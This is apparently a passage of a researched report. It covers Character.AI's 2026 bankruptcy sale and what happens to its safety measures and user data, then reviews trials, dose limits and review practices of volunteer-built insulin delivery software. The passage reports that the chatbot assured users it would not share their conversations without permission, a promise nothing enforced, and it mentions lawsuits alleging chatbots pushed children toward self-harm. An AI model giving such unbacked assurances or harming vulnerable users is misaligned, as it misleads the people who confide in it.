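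Users' preferences should count most when the users are adults who understand the system and bear the consequences themselves. They are a poor guide for a children's robot, or for a companion whose users may become less able to judge it as they grow more attached. In those cases, a group that inherits a system needs outsiders to review what it has decided to keep.

### Selling Character.AI to a new owner

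Character.AI's users may avoid a community takeover, because a buyer proposes to keep the service running. Two former Google researchers started the company, which lets people create and talk to invented characters. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). According to a court filing described in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026), the service had 12 million monthly active users, who typically spent two hours a day on it.

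The company had tightened its safeguards before it failed. It faced investigations and lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children towards suicide and self-harm. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reported that the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with the characters in 2025. In 2026 the company announced that it would direct people who mentioned suicide or self-harm to support, increase its monitoring of conversations and let users block one another. Nearly all of these safeguards operate outside the models, so they depend on whoever runs the service next.

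Selling the whole business could in principle keep these protections in place, but the early terms did little to ensure that. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that the standard contract offered to bidders left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for users' data. In mid-November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been registered in Delaware the previous day and offered $10 million in cash. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that Character.AI later identified the investment firm Octave Advisors as the bidder's backer.

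In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, mainly on privacy grounds. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale would cover conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had confided in characters posing as therapists about eating disorders or thoughts of suicide. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the company's privacy policy or delete a person's data on request.

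Many of these users thought they had a safeguard against this. Smalley quotes the Justice Department as saying that when people asked the chatbot whether it would share their conversations, it replied, "Not without your explicit permission." It also called itself a "safe, confidential space", but the company's privacy policy was ambiguous. No engineer had connected the chatbot's promise to anything that could enforce it, so it gave users no protection once the records went up for sale.

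The attorneys general also made the wider safety argument that the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" required by state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). They noted that the only employee the opening bidder would have to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer. The bidder could also hire the people who monitored conversations, but the contract did not require it to.

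According to the states, Character.AI had also given bidders information about its safety failures that neither the court nor the states had seen. A community group taking over a chatbot service would need that history as much as a buyer does, but a failing company that withholds it from a court is unlikely to give it to volunteers.

Character.ai held its auction on 1 December and announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It is to receive the website and apps, the AI models, the brand and 58 contracts for servers and other infrastructure. Disney separately won a $20 million licence to some of the company's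 technology, which does not cover the app or the chat histories.

The buyer will not receive accounts belonging to users under 18 or any data associated with those accounts, a substantial change from the sale the attorneys general had opposed. Adults are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Character.AI said the buyer was committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards, but did not explain in its announcement how anyone would enforce that commitment, or whether adults could still have their data deleted. As of 5 December the sale still needed a judge's approval. The court had set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

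Removing the minors' accounts may miss a fourteen-year-old who signed up with a false birth date, and her conversations could go to the buyer with the rest. It may also leave intact what the company's models learned from children. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that Character.AI trained its models on users' interactions, and that deleting a conversation afterwards doesn't delete its effect on the weights. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it could establish how the company had built the models. The attorneys general cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, had ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2022 it made the weight-loss company WW International destroy models built on information from children under 13.

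The new owner's finances may affect the safeguards more than the sale contract does. The company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy. Its new owner will have to find more revenue or cut spending, and monitoring conversations costs money without bringing any in. Even if the buyer receives every filter and account record intact, it could still dismantle the protection within a year.

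### What each handover included

| | Moxie | GPT-4o | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took over | Individual owners, with volunteer help | Nobody; some users built substitutes | A new company, if the court approves |
| What the maker handed over | Server software and a final update | No weights | Models, apps, infrastructure contracts and adults' accounts |
| What became of the safeguards | Parents' app, consent check and updates gone; no sign of KidFilter | None passed to imitations on other models | Could transfer, but the buyer must keep paying for them |
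| Who can fix a fault for everyone | Nobody | Nobody, across the imitations | The new owner |
| Who is most exposed | Children aged five to ten | Adults who rely on the companion | Adults, and minors who registered as adults |

The three cases are too few and too different to give a success rate, but they suggest that surrounding safeguards are most likely to survive when someone takes over the whole operation. Keeping safeguards this way means that users give up some privacy, which the Moxie owners did not have to do. Character.AI gave risk scores to users whose conversations it had flagged, and those scores were among the records for sale. Someone with bad intentions could use them to find vulnerable people, though a safety team could also use them to decide whom to watch over. If the court removed all such records to protect users' privacy, the new owner would initially know less about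 who was in danger.

Leaving a system switched off also does more harm in some cases than in others, and the insulin patients' test of "net risk reduction" takes that harm into account. Popular Science describes a woman with severe epilepsy whose experimental brain implant had reportedly ended her seizures. Surgeons removed it after its maker ran out of money. For a patient like her, even a risky way of keeping the device working might have been worth considering. A child whose Moxie has stopped talking has lost a companion, which can be very upsetting, but she is not in physical danger, so it is harder to justify turning the robot back on without the filter its maker had considered necessary.

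Embodied could have made the decision easier for parents, with little risk to anyone's privacy, by publishing a list of the topics KidFilter blocked and the replies Moxie gave instead. The list would have contained no child's data, and volunteers could have built a basic filter from it. The company's release letter did not include one.

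## How safe home-built insulin systems have proved

Some patients build their own insulin systems, and doctors have tested the software in randomised trials and followed more than a thousand of its users. By contrast, nobody knows how many children still use a revived Moxie, or what it has told them. The insulin results are the best evidence that volunteers can maintain software on which lives depend. They show clearly that the software controls blood sugar better than a pump without it, but they provide much less evidence about rare emergencies that could kill someone.

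### What the software controls

The hormone insulin moves sugar (glucose) from the blood into the body's cells. People with type 1 diabetes have to replace it for life, by injection or with a pump that feeds it under the skin. Too much causes low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), which deprives the brain of fuel. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes to a commercial hybrid*, counted an episode as severe if it caused confusion, a seizure or physical impairment and the patient needed another person's help to recover.

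Too little insulin leads to the opposite emergency, diabetic ketoacidosis. Without insulin the body burns fat instead of glucose, and acids called ketones build up in the blood. Ketoacidosis usually needs hospital treatment and can be fatal. Pump users are at particular risk because their pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so a blocked tube can leave them with almost none within hours.

The software that patients build, called open-source automated insulin delivery (AID), runs on a phone or small computer. A glucose sensor takes a reading every few minutes, the program decides how much insulin the pump should give, and the next readings show the effect. According to *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021), one such program, an iPhone app called Loop, predicts the user's glucose from the insulin already delivered, the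 carbohydrates the user has entered, the recent trend and the errors in its earlier predictions. It then raises or lowers the pump's background insulin to bring the prediction closer to a target. If a user goes to bed with normal but falling glucose, Loop can cut her insulin an hour or more before she would have become hypoglycaemic.

Researchers mainly judge these systems by time in range, the share of the day that a person's glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre). One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day. The measure is convenient because a fairly small trial can detect a change in it, but an hour slightly above the range lowers it as much as an hour dangerously below. Studies therefore also report time below 54 milligrams per decilitre and count emergencies separately.

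### Starting with old pumps

Patients had home-built systems before they could buy commercial ones. Diabetes Canada dates the first open-source systems to 2014 and the first commercial ones to 2016. According to The Hospitalist, Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand wrote an algorithm that could link a sensor to older insulin pump models and published the code in 2015.

Home-built systems needed older pumps because a program can adjust a pump only if the pump accepts its commands. Lum and colleagues explain that Loop originally worked with certain Medtronic pumps that could receive "unsecure remote commands". This flaw let patients automate their insulin, though it might also have let a stranger tamper with it. Users had to find a pump old enough to have the flaw, and Type1Better's *Are open-source or commercial automated insulin delivery systems better* notes that home-built systems often use pumps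 that are out of warranty. These pumps are the closest thing in the diabetes movement to abandoned products, because their makers no longer have to replace them when they fail.

Most of the people in the published studies used newer hardware. Loop's developers added support for a current pump, the Omnipod, in April 2019 after months of internal testing, and 90% of the participants in Lum's study used only that pump. Lewis told The Hospitalist that people in Europe, Asia and Australia could buy compatible pumps that were still under warranty. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how safely a community can keep ageing devices running.

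### The CREATE trial

The strongest evidence comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The trial assigned 97 people, 48 of them children, either to open-source automated insulin delivery or to a pump and sensor with no automation between them. The 44 people in the automated group used a modified version of AndroidAPS, a phone app that runs the OpenAPS algorithm. The trial lasted 24 weeks, and the main result came from the last two weeks.

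Average time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the automated group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours 21 minutes more in range each day for people with the software. Children and adults benefited about equally. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis.

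Because the researchers assigned the treatment at random, neither enthusiasm nor technical skill is likely to explain the gain. The comparison also suits the patients' argument about "net risk reduction", since many of them would otherwise have used a pump without automation. The comparison can't show whether the community's software was better or worse than a commercial automated system.

Hardware caused most of the trial's problems. About three months into the study, the pumps' batteries began to drain within hours or days, according to the trial's registry entry, ANZCTR's *Assessing efficacy and safety of Automated Insulin Delivery utilizing open source technology*. The researchers paused recruitment while they had the pumps refurbished, and helped participants continue safely in the meantime. Two people left the automated group because of connection problems. Patients who built such a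 system at home would have had no research team to replace faulty pumps.

For the next 24 weeks, everyone who remained in the trial used the software, and most switched to a different pump. Over the full 48 weeks, time in range averaged 69.1% with the software and 56.9% without it. Still, no one had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. The benefit did not depend on which of the two pumps people used, which is encouraging for a community whose hardware keeps changing. Six people withdrew, all of whom had started the software only in the second half, and three of them blamed the hardware.

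### Eating without telling the system

Nearly all automated systems ask users to announce their meals, because injected insulin works too slowly to easily control the rise in glucose after eating. Some OpenAPS users stopped announcing theirs after developers added features that give frequent small doses when glucose rises unexpectedly. Lal, Braune and colleagues, including Lewis, report in their review *Fully closed-loop systems* (2026) that no commercial system yet had regulatory clearance for use without meal announcements.

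*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reports on CLOSE IT, a randomised trial of using an open-source system without announcing meals. Adults used the system for 12 weeks, then 36 were assigned to stop announcing meals and 37 to continue. After another 12 weeks, average time in range was 66% for those who stopped and 69% for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points in favour of announcing meals, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points in favour to 1.7 points against.

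In the trial, the software controlled glucose nearly as well when adults stopped entering their meals. Both groups used the same open-source system, so the trial did not compare it with a commercial one. Lal and colleagues add that the researchers excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, which may limit how widely the results apply. A 12-month extension was under way when the Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute (2025) announced the first findings.

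### When patients set up the software themselves

CREATE's participants had a clinical team, whereas most early users had a set of instructions and an online forum. Lum and colleagues studied conditions closer to those of early users, following 558 Americans, aged 1 to 71, for six months after they started using Loop. The researchers gave them no guidance on using it, and there was no formal customer support. Participants relied on the community for help and answered weekly questions about emergencies.

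Their average time in range rose from 67% to 73%. Time at dangerously low glucose levels, below 54 milligrams per decilitre, was already only about 0.4% of the day and fell slightly. Nobody had a confirmed case of ketoacidosis, which the researchers defined as one requiring at least a night in hospital.

Severe hypoglycaemia was more common, with 51 confirmed episodes in 35 people, or 18.7 per 100 patient-years. (One patient-year is one person using the system for a year, or two people using it for six months each.) Five episodes involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. The researchers attributed only one of the 51 to Loop, but the cause is difficult to judge because the program adjusts insulin all day and users make mistakes with meals and exercise.

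The same people had reported severe episodes at a rate of 181 per 100 patient-years in the three months before they started. The tenfold fall is weaker evidence that Loop prevents emergencies than it seems, because participants recalled the earlier episodes when they joined, whereas the researchers checked each later report against a definition. Some people may also have started Loop because the previous few months had been unusually bad, and they might have had fewer episodes afterward anyway.

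The people who gave enough data were also not typical patients. About 85% had at least a bachelor's degree or a parent with one, and 70% of those who reported their income lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year. Most already had good glucose control. Another 241 people enrolled but did not qualify for the analysis, nearly all because they sent little or no data. If some of them gave up because Loop worked badly, the published results are too favourable.

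### Comparisons with commercial systems

Patients in many countries can now buy automated insulin systems, so home-built ones need to be compared with those as well as with ordinary pumps. Two Canadian studies compared open-source and commercial systems directly, but neither assigned people at random.

The first study followed 78 adults who had used an automated system for at least three months. According to Type1Better's account, written by the study's lead author, the open-source users' blood sugar was in range for 1 hour 43 minutes longer each day. They also had slightly more episodes of low blood sugar, though none was severe and nobody had ketoacidosis. The open-source users may have spent longer in range simply because they paid more attention to their diabetes.

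They may also have chosen to run their glucose lower. Diana Isaacs, a clinical pharmacist, told The Hospitalist that she expected some people to keep using open-source systems because they wanted lower targets than American regulators allow in approved products. Regulators treat a minimum target as a safeguard, but a well-informed patient may see it as an obstacle to good treatment. Without it, the patient can accept a few more mild lows in exchange for more time in range.

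Hejla and colleagues compared 143 young people on open-source systems with 55 on the commercial Tandem t:slim. They found no significant difference in time in range at any point over 18 months. One person in each group had severe hypoglycaemia with loss of consciousness, and nobody had ketoacidosis.

That comparison offers limited reassurance, because with a single severe event on each side, the study could easily have missed a large difference in risk. By 18 months the researchers had time-in-range data for only 30 of the open-source users. They had also included only people who used a system for at least six months, which leaves out anyone who gave up sooner after a frightening episode. The researchers described their patients as mostly well controlled and "tech-savvy".

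The open-source users in that study also had professional help from BC Diabetes, a public clinic in Vancouver that built and supported their systems. *Improved Glycemia and Quality of Life With Open-Source AID* (Alqahtani, Khan and colleagues) reported results for the clinic's whole group of 1,442 patients from January 2020 to April 2025, covering 1,840 patient-years. Average time in range rose from 58% to 70% after a year among adults, and from 52% to 62% among children. The clinic recorded no deaths, four cases of ketoacidosis and 14 patient-reported episodes of severe hypoglycaemia.

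This is by far the largest study, and it covers several programs, most commonly Loop. Some of its patients probably also appear in Hejla's comparison, since both studies drew on the same clinic in overlapping years and share two authors. Their results therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

### How many emergencies the studies could have missed

When a trial records no emergencies, the true rate may still be well above zero. If emergencies happen independently at a rate of *r* per patient-year, the chance of seeing none in *T* patient-years is *e*^(−*rT*), which drops to 5% when *rT* is about 3. The highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no emergencies is therefore about 3 divided by *T*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

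In CREATE's first 24 weeks, 44 people used the software, for a total of about 20 patient-years. None of them had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, but with so little data, the true rate of each could have been as high as 15 per 100 patient-years (the upper 95% confidence limit). The 53 people without automation had no emergencies either, so we can't tell from the trial whether the software made such emergencies more or less likely.

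The trial's planners knew they would need more time to study emergencies. According to the trial registry ANZCTR, they expected up to 69 patient-years of use, including the continuation, and calculated a 90% chance of detecting an emergency rate as low as 3.4 per 100 patient-years. At that rate, they would have expected about 2.3 emergencies, with about a one in ten chance of seeing none.

The table applies the same 5% standard to the larger studies. The "highest plausible rate" is the event rate at which a study would have a one-in-20 chance of recording so few events. CREATE's 48-week exposure is an estimate.

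| | Patient-years with the software | Severe hypoglycaemia: events | Observed rate per 100 patient-years | Highest plausible rate | Ketoacidosis: events | Observed rate per 100 patient-years | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE, first 24 weeks | about 20 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| CREATE, all 48 weeks | about 60 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Loop study | about 273 | 51 | 18.7 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
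| BC Diabetes | 1,840 | 14 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

These limits allow for chance but not for missed reports, which could matter far more. Most of the BC Diabetes patients used Loop, yet the clinic recorded only 14 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, compared with about 340 expected at the Loop study's rate. Its patients had better support and may have been at lower risk, but much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers counted. Lum's team asked people every week, while the BC Diabetes team looked back through several years of care, and a patient whose family treated an episode at home might never have mentioned it to the clinic.

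A clinic is less likely to miss ketoacidosis because it usually puts people in hospital. But the low rate at one well-supported Canadian clinic may not hold for patients without that support.

Automation itself may make ketoacidosis more common, whoever writes the software. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 review of randomised trials, counted eight cases in the trials that reported them, seven of which were in the automated groups. The reviewers estimated that automation roughly doubled the rate, but the margin of error is wide because there were so few cases. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, found that trial investigators consistently blamed failed infusion sets (the tubing and needle that carry insulin into the body) or people not using the device as instructed, rather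 than the algorithms. Even faultless code from a volunteer cannot prevent a kinked tube, but it can warn the user that glucose is rising despite repeated doses.

To show that severe hypoglycaemia occurs less than once per 100 patient-years, researchers would need 300 patient-years without an episode. That means about 650 people using the software for 24 weeks, nearly 15 times as many as in CREATE. Deaths are even harder to rule out. By the rule of three, no deaths in 1,840 patient-years is compatible with up to about 16 a year among 10,000 users, roughly the number of people thought to use such systems worldwide. Nothing in these studies suggests that the true figure is close to that, but they are too small to exclude it.

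### Fixed software and changing software

The CREATE trial tested what ANZCTR describes as a "locked-down version" of AndroidAPS, which Burnside and colleagues paired with a preproduction pump. Ordinary users, by contrast, can install each new release, change dozens of settings or switch to a fork. None of that happened in the trial, so its results can't show how safe later updates will be.

Isaacs made a similar point to The Hospitalist, saying of the study, "I wouldn't say it's a true mirror of the real world." The investigators had recommended a target range and told participants how long to assume each dose of insulin would remain active, whereas people who build their own systems have no such guidelines.

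The settings matter because, according to Lal and colleagues, the OpenAPS algorithm has more of them to adjust than any other automated insulin system. Ideally, they say, the person adjusting them would understand diabetes, the algorithm and how people use machines, but they acknowledge that few specialists understand all three. There is also no dedicated support line.

CREATE's defenders can reasonably reply that although the researchers modified the app, they kept the standard OpenAPS algorithm, so the community's program still calculated the doses. Most participants were also new to automation. According to The Hospitalist, only 6% of the children and 18% of the adults had used an automated system before, though the trial required at least six months' experience with a pump. HealthDay's *'Open Source' Automated Insulin Delivery Systems Help People With Type 1 Diabetes* quotes Lewis, one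 of the trial's authors, as saying that those who started with the lowest time in range improved the most, which is the opposite of what one would expect if only skilled patients could benefit.

The observational studies also provide some evidence about the safety of updates, because their participants used software that kept changing. Lum's participants ran several variants of Loop, and the BC Diabetes results cover more than five years of releases. If volunteers had often shipped dangerous updates, these studies would probably have recorded more harm. They could still have missed a faulty release that developers withdrew within days, or a fault that affected only people with an unusual combination of settings.

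Together, the studies cover beginners using fixed software with a clinical team, skilled patients using changing software on their own, and a mixed group of patients using changing software with help from a clinic. They largely leave out the people at greatest risk, beginners who install every new release and have nobody to ask for help. Lal and colleagues cite surveys in which many people without technical backgrounds built their own systems successfully, but people who tried and failed are much less likely to appear in a survey of users.

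### Which results belong to the community

CREATE and CLOSE IT mainly show that OpenAPS is a good algorithm. Volunteers wrote it, so people outside a company can produce software good enough for a clinical trial. Another group's software might not do as well, even in the same movement. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes*, a 2021 study, tested AndroidAPS and Loop in diabetic pigs without announcing meals. The pigs spent 58% of the time in range with AndroidAPS and 35% with Loop. During lunch, they spent an average of 1.4% of the time in hypoglycaemia with AndroidAPS and 10% with Loop. Loop's designers expected users to enter their meals, so the test went outside its intended use, but a patient who forgot to enter lunch would also be using it that way.

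The Loop study is better evidence about the community itself, since its participants depended on volunteers for the software, the instructions and help when something broke. Their glucose control improved, and the researchers found no sign that severe hypoglycaemia had become more common. These results are good evidence about a community of motivated users, many of them well-off, who had working pumps and sensors that measured the results. The BC Diabetes study supports a different arrangement, in which volunteers write the software and a professional clinic installs it and looks after the patients.

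Groups that maintain other systems could copy that arrangement more easily than the measurements. Insulin researchers can calculate a rate of harm because they know roughly how many people used the software, for how long, and what happened to them. If the volunteers who took over Juniper, the invented companion chatbot, posted its weights for people to run at home, they would know none of these things. They could still test their copy before releasing it. But by the rule of three, even if Juniper responded well in all 300 varied test conversations about self-harm, it might still fail in one of every hundred such conversations.

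## How volunteers check insulin software

A company that sells insulin pumps employs people to set dose limits, test each new version and investigate complaints. Volunteers who write open-source insulin software have found substitutes for much of this work. They built limits into the dosing rules, made new users unlock some functions in stages, and began reviewing one another's code. A group maintaining a language model could copy most of these practices, but not the dose limits, which protect the patient even when the other checks miss a mistake.

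### Limits on every dose

OpenAPS published its dosing rules in the *OpenAPS Reference Design*. Its original algorithm, oref0, can change only the pump's background rate of insulin. It cannot give a bolus, a larger single dose like those people take with meals. Pumps cap the size of each bolus but generally don't limit how often boluses can be given, so a program that mistakenly kept repeating a bolus command could deliver a lethal amount. Repeating a command to change the background rate only makes that rate last slightly longer.

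The designers also assumed that the program would sometimes lose contact with the pump, so every change to the background rate is temporary, typically lasting 30 minutes. If the connection fails, the pump finishes the temporary rate and returns to the one the patient had programmed. The algorithm therefore has to choose a rate that would be safe even if it never sent another command. The algorithm also returns to the programmed rate when its information conflicts, for example when it predicts low glucose but the latest readings are rising. If glucose is below a set threshold and not recovering, the algorithm stops insulin delivery.

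New users start with an even stricter limit. OpenAPS caps how much the program may add to insulin on board, which is insulin that has entered the body but not finished working, and the default cap is zero. A new system can therefore reduce insulin to prevent low blood sugar, but it can't give extra insulin for high blood sugar until the user raises the cap.

A later algorithm, oref1, does give small boluses, so its developers had to add other safeguards. Before each bolus, the program sets the background rate to zero for long enough that glucose should recover even if the user stops eating. It reads the pump's dose history and checks how much insulin is left in the reservoir, then checks the reservoir again just before dosing. Each bolus can contain at most a third of the insulin that seems necessary, so two controllers acting at once would deliver no more than two thirds. The documentation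 for the AndroidAPS (AAPS) phone app gives that limit as half. At that limit, two controllers could together deliver the full amount, which leaves no margin if the calculation was wrong.

### How a limit overrides the algorithm

Suppose a woman's glucose is steady at 260 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and her target is 100. One unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL, and she has half a unit still working. In its simplest form, the OpenAPS algorithm predicts where her glucose will end up:

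260 − (40 × 0.5) = 240 mg/dL

She needs (240 − 100) ÷ 40, or 3.5, more units to reach her target. Delivering them in half an hour would take 7 units an hour on top of her scheduled rate of 1 unit an hour at this time of night. The algorithm therefore calculates a rate of 8 units an hour.

The program then applies the lowest of three limits:

- the pump's own maximum, which she has set to 10 units an hour;
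- three times her highest scheduled rate of the day, which is 2 units an hour, giving a limit of 6;
- four times her current scheduled rate, giving a limit of 4.

The pump delivers 4 units of insulin an hour, half what the algorithm calculated, so over 30 minutes the patient gets 1.5 extra units instead of 3.5. If the sensor is right, her glucose stays high for longer. The program recalculates every five minutes.

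If the sensor is wrong and her glucose is really 150, the limit may prevent an emergency. The insulin already working and the extra 1.5 units would bring her down to about 70, the bottom of the normal range. By the same arithmetic, the full dose of 3.5 units would take her below zero, so she would have severe hypoglycaemia long before all the insulin had worked. If one unit covers 10 grams of carbohydrate for her, she could counteract the limited dose with 15 grams of sugar but would need 35 grams for the full one.

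A sensor that stayed wrong could keep triggering the maximum rate, so the cap on insulin on board also matters. If she had left that cap at zero, the program would not have raised her rate.

AndroidAPS adds limits that users can't exceed through the ordinary settings. AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features* lists the highest background rate as 2 units an hour for a child, 5 for a teenager and 10 for most adults. The child's limit would stop a parent from accidentally setting 20 instead of 2. But the parent has to choose the right patient type for the right limits to apply, and anyone who builds the app can change them in the code.

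### Making users earn automation

People build AndroidAPS for themselves, so its developers can't assume that a nurse has taught each user how it works. Instead, the app takes new users through ten objectives, described in AAPS's *Completing the Objectives*, and unlocks functions as they progress. The first eight take about six weeks, and the last two can take another three months.

In the third objective, users take a multiple-choice exam in which each wrong answer locks the question for an hour. In the fourth, the app only suggests changes, and the user has to enter at least 20 of them into the pump by hand over at least seven days. The app first acts on its own in the sixth objective, when it can reduce insulin to prevent low glucose but can't add insulin to correct high glucose. Users must spend five days at this stage before the app can make those corrections. The app can't give small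 automatic boluses until the ninth objective, which lasts at least 28 days.

This order gives users time to notice bad settings before the app can do much damage. If someone has overstated how much insulin she needs, for example, she will see the app suggest too much while she can still reject it. The exam is a weaker check, since people who get stuck can ask for hints on Facebook. None of the objectives tests the code, so a well-trained user could still install a faulty update.

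AndroidAPS (AAPS) also limits how long an old version can run automatically. According to the AAPS *Release notes*, a copy past its expiry date stops adjusting insulin and only makes suggestions. An older version of the notes gave continuing bug reports from very old copies as the reason. Volunteers can't recall an app from a stranger's phone, but the expiry date lets them stop an outdated copy from adjusting insulin on its own. However, a user who doesn't update in time loses automation even if her copy was working well.

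### From a proposed change to a release

Programmers keep parallel versions of a project's code, called branches, so that they can work on one while people use another. In LoopKit's documentation for the iPhone app Loop, main is the released branch and dev is where development happens between releases. The volunteer newsletter Loop and Learn (2024) told people using dev to switch to main "NOW", because very large changes were about to reach dev without warning. Ordinary users are safer on main if developers move changes there only after testing them.

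Peer review means another developer reads a change before it goes in. Reviewers need code they can read, but in iAPS, an iPhone app based on the OpenAPS algorithm, the algorithm came in a compressed form that ran quickly and was very hard to follow. The volunteers who made Trio, a fork of iAPS, reconstructed readable source code and published it, according to the release notes for Trio 0.2.0. In *iAPS with autoISF*, another developer, mountrcg, reported having to disable a feature in a separate version of iAPS because the lead developer had not published the algorithm code it needed.

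Reviewers can also discover safeguards that nobody has documented. In a GitHub discussion, a Trio contributor mapped the calculations the app made before calling the dosing algorithm, so the team could check them before changing anything. Another developer pointed out a restriction on dosing at very high glucose readings that came from iAPS and did not appear in the app's settings. A programmer tidying up the code could easily have deleted this restriction without knowing what it was for.

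Automated testing seems less developed. The original OpenAPS code includes tools that use people's past glucose data to simulate the effect of different settings. At a 2025 developer meeting, OpenAPS co-founder Scott Leibrand called these tools underused (Loop and Learn, 2025). Others at the meeting were translating the algorithm from JavaScript into Swift, Apple's programming language. Automated testing suits a translation well because the old and new programs should calculate the same dose from the same data, and any difference needs an explanation.

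Simulated patients would also let developers compare different algorithms. *Open source automated insulin delivery* (Oliver, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) asked the community to have its algorithms peer-reviewed and to test them all in a standard simulation. But a simulation may leave out the meal, illness or faulty pump that causes trouble, so developers still need volunteers to try new versions. These volunteers let software that may have serious faults control their insulin doses.

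### Why Trio split from iAPS

Trio began because some iAPS contributors thought the project's checks had not kept up with its popularity. One of them, Magnus Reintz, explained the dispute in a post that Loop and Learn reprinted in February 2024. The lead developer, Jon B. Mårtensson, decided when to accept and release changes. Reintz and several others had asked for programmers to work in pairs, for proper release testing and for better documentation. They had also brought in Dana Lewis and Leibrand to help find a safe way to proceed.

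Mårtensson nevertheless moved everything from the development branch into main and released it as iAPS 3.0. Reintz said that some of the code had been tested for only a couple of days and that the new dose calculator and remote controls needed a wider trial. He advised anyone using the release to carry sugar, spare pump supplies and insulin pens. Loop and Learn's installation tool kept offering the previous version, 2.3.3, as "tested main".

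The main source for Mårtensson's reasons is Reintz, who said Mårtensson spent most of his free time on the app. Mårtensson believed the proposed changes would slow development and take away his freedom to decide what to do with it. Reintz agreed, but still wanted the changes because iAPS no longer had just a few advanced users.

Mårtensson was open about some of the risks. The version 3.0 notes in iAPS's *Releases* warned that the new calculator could recommend insulin even when the forecast showed glucose falling below target. He had added the forecast to the same screen so that users could see this before confirming a dose. The iAPS project page also called the app "highly experimental" and invited others to contribute code.

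The volunteers who left cited "differing views on development, open source, and peer review" on Trio's project page. They opened their code for beta testing on 13 May 2024, prepared a release candidate on 29 July and released Trio 0.2.0 in August. The Nightscout Foundation, a diabetes software charity, hosts the project. Trio's developers said this would keep it "in the hands of the community rather than a single individual".

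The slower process found faults. Version 2.3.3, which volunteers had been recommending as the tested version, had a bug in its link to Apple's Health app that could crash the software whenever it calculated a dose. An older bug could cut the connection to the pump when a user restarted the phone, and people with an Omnipod, a disposable pump worn on the skin, had no way to reconnect it. Trio's developers fixed both. But the clinical studies of open-source insulin systems don't compare Trio with iAPS, so they can't show whether Trio's users were harmed less.

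The split also had drawbacks. People who switched had to enter their settings again, and Omnipod users had to start a new pump. Mårtensson's project, iAPS, continued separately and had reached version 8.0.0 by November 2025. The fork therefore let users choose more heavily reviewed software but didn't change how iAPS worked.

### Loosened limits and known failures

Trio's developers loosened some defaults while tightening their checks. In version 0.2.0, they lowered the minimum safety threshold from 65 to 60 mg/dL to bring it closer to oref0, an older algorithm. This threshold is the lowest setting for the glucose level at which the program suspends insulin. The change is small and probably matters most to people with low glucose targets, but it lets the program keep giving insulin slightly longer as glucose falls. Consistency with oref0 doesn't show that 60 is as safe as 65.

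In the release notes for Trio 0.7.0, published in 2026, the developers explained why they had removed the hidden restriction on very high readings. It had stopped the app from giving extra insulin when a sensor stayed at 400 mg/dL, in case the sensor was faulty. They said users rarely did the finger-prick test needed to reset the restriction, so their glucose stayed high for long periods. The developers judged this more harmful than the risk of a faulty sensor. They may well be right, since a safeguard can hurt people by withholding treatment, but the notes included no figures that would let an outsider check.

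In iAPS, Mårtensson relaxed a limit on the carbohydrate ratio, the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. He first allowed ratios as low as 1 gram per unit, at users' request, and lowered the minimum to 0.1 in the next version. At 0.1, the dose for a 50-gram meal is 500 units, an enormous overdose for almost anyone. The separate limit on bolus size should stop the pump from delivering that dose, but a user who mistypes the ratio has one fewer check.

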